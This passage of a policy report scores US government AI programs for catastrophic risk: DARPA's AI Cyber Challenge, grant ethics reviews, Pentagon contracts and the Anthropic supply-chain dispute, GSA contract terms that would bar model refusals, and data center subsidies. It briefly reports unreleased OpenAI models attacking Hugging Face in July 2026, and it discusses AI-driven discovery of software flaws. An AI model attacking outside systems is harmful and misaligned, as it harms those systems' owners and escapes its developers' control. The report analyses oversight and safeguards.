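Teams with small awards face a go/no-go decision after about six months, which determines whether they can compete for the larger ones. They currently have to show that AI gives them a scientific advantage. The department could add a test for dangerous capabilities at the same point, before it commits the larger sum.

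### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced the contest in August 2023. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave the teams credits to use the companies' models. Seven teams reached the final, which ended in August 2025. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

The organizers planted flaws in real software that hospitals, utilities and other essential services rely on. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied repairs for 11 such flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

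Finding a flaw and repairing it are different skills, and only the first is much use to an attacker. To get credit for a discovery, a system had to produce an input that triggered the flaw. An attacker needs such an input too, though taking control of a program takes more work than crashing it. DARPA encouraged repairs by giving more points for them than for discoveries. Even so, the systems found 11 planted flaws that none of them could fix. In real software, an attacker who ran the systems before the defenders did could have tried to exploit those flaws.

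DARPA also required the finalists to publish their code, which gave attackers and defenders access at the same time, but at first the code was of little use to either. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a paper by members of the winning team, found that all seven systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them because they depended on cloud infrastructure set up for the contest. The researchers built a framework that runs such systems on ordinary computers, moved their own system to it, and then found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight open-source projects.

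| Criterion | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability link | High | Evidence: finding flaws was a stated aim |
| Acceleration | Medium, or low in hindsight | Judgment |
| Recipient and diversion | High | Evidence: the code is public |
| Safeguard conditions | Medium | Mostly evidence: maintainers received reports of the real flaws, but the code had no restrictions |
| Protective benefit | Medium | Evidence for the repairs, judgment about who gained more |

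The acceleration score depends on what counts as spending on the same goal. DARPA's prizes came to $29.5 million over two years. If others' spending brought the yearly total for this specialized work to $100 million, the contest sped up progress by almost a month per year. If general-purpose models would have acquired the skill anyway, the speedup was about half an hour. The second figure now looks closer to the truth, since general-purpose models were finding and exploiting unknown flaws within a year of the contest's final. An auditor in 2023 could not have known that, and would have been right to score the contest's acceleration as medium.

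These scores lead to a redesign, the same result as for the university team that wanted computing time. DARPA could have given the code to maintainers some months before everyone else. Or, if the software that repairs flaws could be separated from the software that finds them, DARPA could have published the repair software at once and held back the rest, since a maintainer who already has a bug report needs only the repair.

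This verdict may seem harsh for a program that did what it promised, and delaying the code's release would also have delayed the improvements that independent researchers made to it. The contest shows that an auditor can tell defensive effects from offensive ones without relying on the sponsor's intentions, by checking how many flaws were repaired for each one found and who received the tool first. The Genesis Mission has no comparable figures for any of its biology projects.

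### Two reviews that were conditions of funding

Stanford University has tried something similar on a small scale. In its Ethics and Society Review, researchers who apply for certain AI grants write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel of faculty from several fields reads the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the money until they complete the process.

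*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) studied the review's first year, which covered 41 proposals. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the true share who felt that influence could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. Researchers who depend on the same program for future grants also have a reason to answer favorably. Still, they were more receptive to the review than the Pentagon was to arms control officials.

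The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the involvement of affected people, dual use, and whether data sets were representative. Only dual use bears directly on catastrophic risk. The process could easily give dual use more weight by asking each applicant which named capability the project might advance and who will get the model. But the Stanford design does not measure acceleration, and a professor may not know how close other laboratories are to the same advance. The Genesis Mission's 278 awards are also almost seven times as many as the Stanford panel handled that year, and many need reviewers who understand RNA or reactor physics.

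The European Union has applied ethics review to research grants on a far larger scale. Every applicant to its Horizon Europe program completes an ethics self-assessment. Experts screen the proposals that the European Commission intends to fund and look more closely at those with serious issues. They can clear a project, clear it with conditions, or refuse it. Any conditions become part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can later check whether the researchers meet them.

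The self-assessment's AI section covers matters such as discrimination, influence on human decisions, and harm to society or the environment. A separate security review covers potential misuse of the results. So the EU already has procedures, at least in outline, for three of the criteria: a question about misuse, conditions in the contract, and a way to check those conditions. Like Stanford, it reviews one project at a time and doesn't estimate how much sooner a capability will arrive.

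### Where the criteria ran out

The criteria worked best where someone had published what a program does. A few slides were enough to clear the self-improvement team, and DARPA's counts allowed a protective benefit to be scored as more than a claim. The criteria failed completely on the biosecurity computing project because it lacked the two or three paragraphs of public description needed to assess it.

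Genesis-Science-1 shows a fault in the decision rule. The rule takes no action on a general model with low acceleration, even if anyone can download it, which makes sense for a model that lags behind others already in circulation. But Genesis-Science-1 will learn from material that the national laboratories have never released in this form, so it could outperform every public model at one task while being ordinary at most others. A score based on its budget would not reflect that. For any model whose weights will become public, the agency should therefore replace the estimate of acceleration with a test of the finished model against the best models already available for download, and write that test into the agreement before sharing the data.

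## How do government purchases fare?

Agencies usually buy AI systems to help with their own work and give little thought to how the sale affects the developer. But a purchase can affect catastrophic risk by giving the developer money and prestige, by creating demand for particular abilities, such as cyberattack or the control of autonomous weapons, and by setting contract terms that require safeguards or remove existing ones.

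The Pentagon's contracts with the leading AI developers do all of this. They are also unusually well documented because of two court cases and a public-records lawsuit.

### What the Pentagon bought

In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts mention refining frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

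The department may also brief the companies on threats and missions and give them benchmark data sets for military tasks. An auditor should look closely at the data sets, because developers can use a benchmark to see what to improve and whether they have succeeded. A good benchmark could therefore advance a military capability more than the payment does.

In return, the companies provide forecasts of the risks their upcoming models may pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that the government should rely on independent assessments. The forecasts could still be useful, since developers know about their unreleased models before anyone else. But an auditor should treat them as a sponsor's claims.

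### How much the money matters

In spring 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $30 billion and OpenAI's was about $25 billion. A $200 million contract spread over two years brings in at most $100 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue or 0.4% of OpenAI's, which is one to two days of sales for each company.

Actual payments may be far below the ceiling. Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that the department initially paid OpenAI only $2 million. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command as the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

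If all four developers received the full amount and spent all of it on research, the formula for time gained would give about 16 hours a year at $109 billion of total AI investment, or three and a half hours at $500 billion. Both are low scores for acceleration, and the true figure is probably even lower because the companies have to spend much of the money on delivering the product.

The prestige of selling to the government is harder to value in dollars. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, the company gave a court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Losing the government's approval could therefore cost a developer much more than losing the contract. But the estimate is Anthropic's, and much of the threatened loss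 came from a ban on other defense contractors using its products.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By January 2026 the terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the defense department used the model.

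In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into every AI contract. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

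Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that a ban on unlawful surveillance would not be enough, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main reason was that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, wrote that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Under Secretary Emil Michael added a security argument. He wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and had questioned a contractor about the model's use in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him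 doubt that the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

The argument about control is stronger than the one about sabotage. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and by then no one disputed that Anthropic had no back door into deployed systems. But depending on one supplier is dangerous for a military, whatever the supplier's motives. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael later called this reliance a mistake in its own right.

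### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and stretched the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

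On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that the second law is broader and covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority also reasoned that Anthropic influences Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use an old version forever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a company that openly enforces its contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

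Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings of this kind in three major cases since 2018. The second label remains in force. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, so Anthropic would not automatically regain that business if it won.

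If the majority's reading stands, a developer could count as a supply chain risk just because it trains its models to refuse certain military requests. That would probably influence other developers more than a $200 million contract.

### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clause, which permits use of the system for "all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. A March 2 amendment bans intentional surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

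OpenAI says it can also enforce its limits. It runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff help oversee the work. It says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

Other large companies, including Google and xAI, agreed to "any lawful use" on classified networks, according to the New York Times report *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work*, reposted by Currier (2026).

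| Agreement | Permitted use | Stated limits | Can the developer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Many national security tasks, including offensive cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | No |
| OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | All lawful purposes | No intentional surveillance of Americans; no directing weapons where existing rules require human control | Yes, by its own account |
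| Google and xAI | Any lawful use | Not published | Not published |

As written, OpenAI's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's, because it forbids little that existing rules allow. It may still be stronger in practice if someone can check compliance, since a limit that nobody can check depends entirely on the buyer's good faith. Outsiders can't tell, because the government redacted the contract's entire "System Oversight" section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

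One released document described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI says it rejected this language and that the final contract does not include it. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. Even if it was only a draft, it shows that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals. Fewer refusals could be harmless, because an analyst who studies weapons needs a model that will discuss them, but they could also remove a barrier to misuse.

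### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates standing contracts from which other agencies can order. In March 2026 it proposed an AI clause for these contracts that would have granted the government a license for any lawful purpose. The clause went further than the Pentagon's terms by also prohibiting AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies" (Gibson Dunn, 2026). It would also have overridden the supplier's own commercial terms.

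According to Fox Rothschild (2026), the draft would also have required contractors to disclose the AI systems they used in their work. Those disclosures would have helped an auditor fill the gaps in today's program lists.

Suppliers objected to the clause, and GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that GSA delayed it after they asked for more time. The clause posed a particular problem for small resellers, such as Baker Botts's example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with every provision, even though it had bought access to the model on standard terms it could not negotiate.

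GSA published a much milder version on June 17. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the new draft pulls back from the sweeping license and gives suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA ends a contract for cause. The draft focuses on protecting government data inside language models. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) still described it as a proposal in July.

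### Scores for the purchases

| Purchase | Capability link | Acceleration | Recipient and diversion | Safeguard conditions | Protective benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts, cyber work | High | Low | Medium | Medium for OpenAI, unknown for others | Low | Added conditions |
| Pentagon contracts, office and logistics tools | Medium | Low | Low | Same as above | Low | No action |
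| A civilian purchase under GSA's March draft | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low | No action |

The acceleration scores come from arithmetic, but the capability link scores are judgments based on contract language, because the government redacted the later lists of what it was buying. Protective benefit scores low because nobody has published a measurement of it. Michael reports that soldiers like the new models, but their approval doesn't show whether the purchases reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

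The last row shows a fault in the criteria. A program gets the lowest score for safeguards if it requires none, but GSA's March draft would have done worse by overriding safeguards that suppliers already had. The decision rule would still have approved the purchase because it involved so little money, even though the draft clause would apply the same license to a $10,000 order as to a $200 million one.

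The auditor should therefore review standard contract terms separately, regardless of purchase size, and mainly check how widely any looser rules apply. They affect only the government's use if the developer supplies it with a separate model, as Anthropic did, but they change the safeguards for all the developer's customers if it loosens the model it sells to everyone.

A government that removes every limit on surveillance could use AI to entrench itself. An auditor should also consider the risk from suppliers, because a company would have a worrying amount of power if the government could not do without software it controls. Buying from several suppliers reduces that risk without requiring any of them to weaken their safeguards.

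### The case for buying more

Vaintrob, writing for the research group Forethought, argues that the US government is adopting AI too slowly. Officials without good tools would struggle to follow what companies and their AI systems are doing, let alone regulate them. Companies that supply the technology could use their position to escape oversight. An agency that delays may also end up adopting AI during a crisis, with no time for testing or training.

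Some evidence suggests a gap even in the department that buys the most AI. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could get done what took four hours on government systems, which did not allow staff to build AI agents.

Vaintrob acknowledges the main objections, which are that heavy reliance on AI may weaken oversight of the companies that supply it and that automated military systems could escalate a conflict. The Brennan Center calls many claims about the effectiveness of military AI untested. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site, that proper testing takes far longer than the 2025 contracts seemed to allow, and that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office.

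The case for adoption is persuasive for agencies that would use AI to oversee AI. Vaintrob's examples include government scientists who test new models quickly and officials who monitor compliance with export controls. The case is much weaker for spending on "warfighting", and the Defense Department accounts for nearly all the potential value of federal AI contracts. An auditor could credit a purchase with protective benefit if the agency named the oversight task and measured whether staff did it better with the tool. Most such tasks would need good access to frontier models but not a very large contract.

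### What a buyer could require

A buyer who wanted to reduce catastrophic risk could put a few specific duties in the contract:

- The developer hands over its test results for dangerous capabilities before delivery and again before each major update, and lets government testers repeat the important ones.
- It protects the model's weights to a named security standard, which an inspector can check.
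- It reports serious incidents within a fixed time, perhaps the 24 hours that the biology policy allows, including incidents in its own laboratories.
- It gives notice before it weakens a safeguard that the agency relies on.

The duty to report should cover unreleased models. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released, so a contract that covered only the delivered product would not have required a report of the incident. Vaintrob advises keeping safeguards few and easy to follow, since agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, when they are most needed.

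There is good evidence that buyers can change what suppliers do, but much of it comes from cases where safeguards were loosened. Under pressure from the Pentagon, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and the other developers accepted "any lawful use". When Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission. OpenAI's March amendment tightened safeguards by adding an explicit ban on domestic surveillance within days of the original deal, though public criticism may have influenced that change more than the buyer did.

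The best evidence for protective conditions comes from security requirements. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance so that it could handle classified work. Claude also received the highest federal cloud security certifications for unclassified data. The court's order doesn't describe what Anthropic had to change to qualify, but the company evidently thought the business was worth the effort.

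None of these cases involved a buyer who demanded tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's refusal suggests that a customer who provides 0.3% of a company's revenue cannot force it to abandon a principle it considers central. Test results and incident reports would be much easier to get, because leading developers already run many of these tests and would mainly have to share the results.

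## How do subsidies for chips, power and data centers fare?

A government has more leverage over a company that wants to build a data center than over one that sells it software. The government controls permits and some of the best sites, and it can grant tax breaks worth far more than a Pentagon contract.

### What the support costs and where it appears

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for grants to build and equip chip factories. It also created a tax credit for the same factories, which Congress raised in 2025 from 25% to 35% of the investment. The credit has no overall cap, so its cost depends on how much companies build.

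The 2025 tax law also lets companies deduct the full cost of servers in the year they buy them, instead of over six tax years. They still pay the tax, but later. On $1 billion of servers, with a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate, the delay is worth about $26 million, or 2.6% of the price. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a projection of close to $600 billion in American AI investment for 2026. If half of that went to servers, the faster write-off would be worth about $8 billion, more than twice what the government spends on AI research outside defense.

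More than 30 states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and local governments often waive property tax too. Pike County (2026), in southern Ohio, published draft terms in November for a campus of up to 17 buildings with OpenAI as the tenant. Each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, the developer, SB Energy, would pay schools and local governments $1.5 billion over the life of the deal, and would pay another $300 million if a new port authority exempted its construction materials from sales tax. To calculate the subsidy, an auditor would need to know how much tax the buildings would otherwise have owed.

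| Support | Does it appear in a budget? |
|---|---|
| Chip factory grants | Yes, as spending |
| Chip factory credit and faster write-offs | Only as estimates of lost revenue |
| State and local tax exemptions | Not in the federal budget; some states estimate the lost revenue |
| Federal loans | Only the expected cost to the government, not the amount lent |
| Federal land and quicker permits | Barely: rent is income, and staff time is part of ordinary budgets |
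| Shares in companies | The purchase does, but not the influence that comes with it |

### Two executive orders

Six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites they could lease for frontier AI data centers, with the aim of having the data centers at full capacity by the end of 2027. The order was therefore a plan to speed up AI, but with conditions.

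President Trump revoked it in July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025).

| Subject | Biden's order (14141) | Trump's order (14318) |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Winners of a competition to build frontier AI data centers on federal land | Any AI data center that needs more than 100 megawatts, and many of its suppliers |
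| Support | Land at fair market value, quicker permits | Land, quicker permits, and possible loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase commitments |
| Planned work | Applicants describe the frontier training they intend to do | No requirement |
| Security | Sites follow federal standards that protect model weights | No requirement for weights |
| Testing | Operators sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating models built, run or stored there | No requirement |
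| Investors | Companies report them, and officials can limit their role | No requirement |
| Electricity | New clean power that matches the site's use hour by hour | No clean power requirement; gas and coal equipment qualifies for support |

Biden's conditions were weaker than they look in a table. The departments had to impose them only where they judged that doing so was consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. The testing agreement was supposed to "facilitate" research and evaluations, but it set no pass mark and gave nobody the power to stop a training run. It also bound whoever owned or operated the data center, who might only be renting it to the company training the model. These terms would score medium for safeguards, one of the five criteria.

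They were never properly tested, because the Energy Department sought bids for its main sites only after Trump had revoked the order. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), for example, invited offers for a site in Kentucky that November and cited Trump's order as one of its reasons.

Trump's order doesn't stop an agency from negotiating its own conditions. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, shows how much a federal landlord can ask. Bidders must be American companies with majority American ownership, and they must disclose foreign ties and report any change within 15 business days. The department keeps checking for foreign influence throughout the lease, can terminate the lease over a risk that the tenant cannot reduce, and must approve any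 sublease. The tenant must also put up a bond to pay for removing its buildings when the lease ends. These terms screen tenants well, and the department has enough leverage to add a clause about what AI models they train.

One provision of Trump's order would be a bad model for a program audit. It presumes that the government lacks substantial control over a project if federal aid covers less than half of the cost, so grants, loans and tax breaks below that level would normally need no environmental review. An AI audit with the same rule would exclude nearly every data center, because they are mostly privately funded.

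### What the government has leased so far

The Energy Department turned down the Oak Ridge bids for the time being to focus on two former uranium enrichment plants, Portsmouth in Ohio and Paducah in Kentucky. In late August 2026 it was still working to complete and sign both leases, Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

Portsmouth is by far the larger. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, plans 10 gigawatts of data centers there (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years, and the first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028. One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 homes, by the rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

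The investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected end of construction. The announcement names the developer and the power companies but does not name any AI company as a tenant.

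Two other sites are less advanced. In July the department chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina for an AI project with 2 gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The law firm Perkins Coie describes a similar competition in Idaho, where bidding closed in November 2025.

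Who owns the land under the Ohio project matters a great deal for an audit. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) first reported in June that SB Energy's permit applications show data centers on a little over 1,000 acres of private land around the federal site. It is unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings will stand on federal land. If they don't, even Biden's conditions would not have covered them, although the project began as a federal one and Energy Department officials promoted it.

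### Why computing is hard to score

Trump's order treats training, simulation, synthetic data and the everyday running of models as the same kind of use. These uses share the same chips, and the split between them can change within days, as it did when OpenAI restricted its work on Astra.

An outsider might not notice if the Ohio campus trained a frontier model. As a rough estimate, its first 800 megawatts would run 400,000 chips if each needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling. At the speed assumed earlier for the university's supercomputer grant, those chips would take about a week to reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. If the campus spent one week training such a model and the other 51 answering customers' questions, a yearly report of its electricity use would look much the same as if it had answered questions all year.

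The landlord may not know more either. In Ohio, the Energy Department would own some of the land, SB Energy would own and operate the buildings, and OpenAI would use the chips. SB Energy can see how much power OpenAI draws and perhaps how many chips are working together, but only OpenAI knows what a model is learning. SB Energy would therefore have to write any testing condition in the federal lease into OpenAI's lease, just as exporters have to pass license conditions on to their buyers.

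Biden's order called for applicants to describe the training they planned. This was sensible, but a 20-year lease will outlast any such plan. It would be better to require the tenant to give notice before each training run above an agreed size and to report the results of its dangerous-capability tests afterwards. The auditor could then score the largest runs and ignore uses such as customer service chatbots.

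### Would companies have built the data centers anyway?

Estimates of how much tax incentives influence investment vary widely. In 2019 Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the data center investment by companies using the state's sales tax exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. In 2018 the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies of business incentives in general and concluded that incentives probably change the decisions of only 2% to 25% of the companies that receive them.

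Both estimates could be right. A data center can serve customers from almost anywhere, and its owner replaces expensive servers every few years, so sales tax affects its location more than it affects a car factory's. But both estimates concern whether a project comes to a particular state. If an exemption moves a data center from Ohio to Virginia, the model inside it will be just as capable and arrive just as soon. For an audit of AI risk, the additionality of a state tax break is probably much closer to 0 than to 0.9.

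Federal land could have a larger effect, because a site with spare transmission capacity may open years before one without it. The first 800 megawatts in Ohio will run mainly on the existing grid. Beyond that, SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on gas plants and over $4 billion on transmission, as it would probably have to on any site of that size. So federal land probably speeds up the first phase most. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department required projects to be viable without any government contribution apart from its energy loans, which can cover up to 80% of eligible costs. This suggests that officials do not think cheap land determines whether a company builds.

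The table uses the formula for time gained to give a rough scale. It assumes total spending of $1.5 trillion a year. That figure comes from a forecast, cited by the Congressional Research Service, of about $7.5 trillion worldwide from 2026 through 2030. Paducah costs about $20 billion a year over five years, and at the same cost per gigawatt, the full Portsmouth campus would cost about $93 billion a year over six.

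| Share of the campus that exists only because of federal support | Paducah, time gained per year | Portsmouth, time gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.4 days | 11 days |
| A quarter | 15 hours | 3 days |
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 hours |

The lower rows use Bartik's range for lack of a better estimate. The estimates are averages for AI as a whole, and they may understate the effect on the frontier, because most of the Ohio computing would go to one company that trains frontier models. But if the support only lets a campus open a year early, the gain stops growing after that year.

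### Scores for the two campuses

| Criterion | Portsmouth | Paducah |
|---|---|---|
| Capability link | High: OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability in Astra, and the campus would probably run its successors | Medium until a tenant is known |
| Acceleration | Low or medium | Low or medium |
| Recipient and diversion | Medium: a known company would hold the models | Medium if the lease requires vetting of tenants, otherwise high |
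| Safeguard conditions | Low under Trump's order alone | Low under Trump's order alone |
| Protective benefit | Low | Low |
| Decision | Added conditions | No action or added conditions |

The acceleration scores are guesses about how much would have happened without the subsidies, but the decision for Portsmouth is the same at either level. Under the rule, the decision for Paducah could change to a halt if a frontier developer moved in without being vetted, so the department should decide how it will approve tenants before it signs.

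The subsidies score low on protective benefit because the only argument for it so far is rivalry with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the Paducah project will help ensure that the United States "wins the AI race". The department's announcement includes none of the evidence needed to credit this argument.

Chip factory grants do better. A factory in Arizona adds little to the world's supply if the company would otherwise have made the same chips in Taiwan, so acceleration is probably low. The CHIPS Act also bars recipients for ten years from significantly expanding advanced chipmaking in China or other countries of concern, and the government can reclaim the grant if they do. This condition doesn't cover how customers use the chips, but it is a precedent for attaching security conditions to industrial subsidies, and large companies accepted it.

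### Would conditions push construction abroad?

A developer that dislikes the terms can build in another country, which may offer cheap power without similar conditions. The United States would then lose the jobs and tax revenue, and the model weights might be stored where its inspectors have no right to enter. Even Biden's order stated that building AI at home helps keep powerful systems away from adversaries. Conditions that drove training overseas could therefore make everyone less safe.

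This argument is stronger for some conditions than for others. Biden's order put tests and security standards in the same package as clean power, labor standards and a preference for American chips. The power requirement was probably the most burdensome. SB Energy plans more than 9 gigawatts of gas generation, and finding enough new clean power to match its use every hour could have delayed the campus by years. A team of 20 government evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.05% of what Paducah's investors plan to spend. It seems very unlikely that anyone would move a $100 billion project to another continent over that. Strong protection for model weights would cost more and could slow researchers down, so it is the safety condition most likely to drive companies away, though a government worried about rivals also has the most reason to insist on it.

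A company could also avoid conditions on federal land by building on adjacent private land, which is easier than moving abroad. SB Energy already has options to buy such land in Ohio. A developer could also use the federal site to serve customers and train its models elsewhere. To prevent both, the government could attach the conditions to the developer instead of the site, so that a company taking federal land, loans or fast permits for one campus would have to agree to testing of all its frontier models. Some companies would refuse support on these terms, but the government would then no longer be helping them, which is enough to meet the criteria.

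Europe does much of this through general law. In 2025 the European Commission set out plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and a €20 billion fund to help build them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties apply with or without subsidized chips, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving from a gigafactory to a private site. Moving abroad also does little to avoid them, because the Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer trained them.

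Britain launched its AI Growth Zones in January 2025 to give data centers faster planning decisions and grid connections, and it chose sites chiefly for their land, power and local benefits. It has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Making support conditional on model testing would therefore achieve more in a British zone than in an EU gigafactory, where the law already requires most of that testing. But the condition would also be more likely to drive construction away, because zones compete with sites in other countries and a developer can train a model elsewhere and still sell it in Britain.

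### The government as shareholder

Governments can also take a share of the company they support. The Congressional Research Service reports that American agencies have made deals for equity, revenue sharing or voting rights with private firms, many of them in minerals, chips and quantum computing. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from CHIPS Act grants that had been awarded but not yet paid. According to Intel, the government got no board seat or special right to information, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. This is a very poor arrangement for an auditor, because it gives the government a financial interest in the company's growth without a better view of what the company is doing.

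The US government may next take shares in AI developers. President Trump has reportedly discussed the idea with companies. A Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would make certain AI companies hand over half their equity to a public fund, with voting rights and board seats. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI start-ups in 2026. Chinese government funds have invested in AI for more than a decade, often in return for a say in decisions. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 71% of the Chinese AI firms with both public and private venture capital got the public money first. If private investors treat public investment as a signal, a small public stake could have a large effect on acceleration.

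A government stake with board seats could be a powerful safeguard, because directors can ask for test results and vote to delay a model. But the stake would also give the government a financial reason not to use those powers. If the public fund held half of a company worth $1 trillion, and a delay cut the company's value by 10%, the fund would lose $50 billion. Under the Senate bill, the fund would pay the public directly, so voters would notice the loss.

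## How do export policies fare?

A government can gain from a company's growth without owning shares in it. When the United States reopened sales of advanced AI chips to China, it also arranged to collect a 25% fee from the exporters, according to Tom's Hardware.

The rule behind those sales took effect on January 15, 2026. It covers Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best, along with AMD's similar MI325X and anything slower. Officials previously presumed they would deny licenses to export these chips to China, but they now decide case by case if the exporter meets nine requirements.

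### Nine certifications

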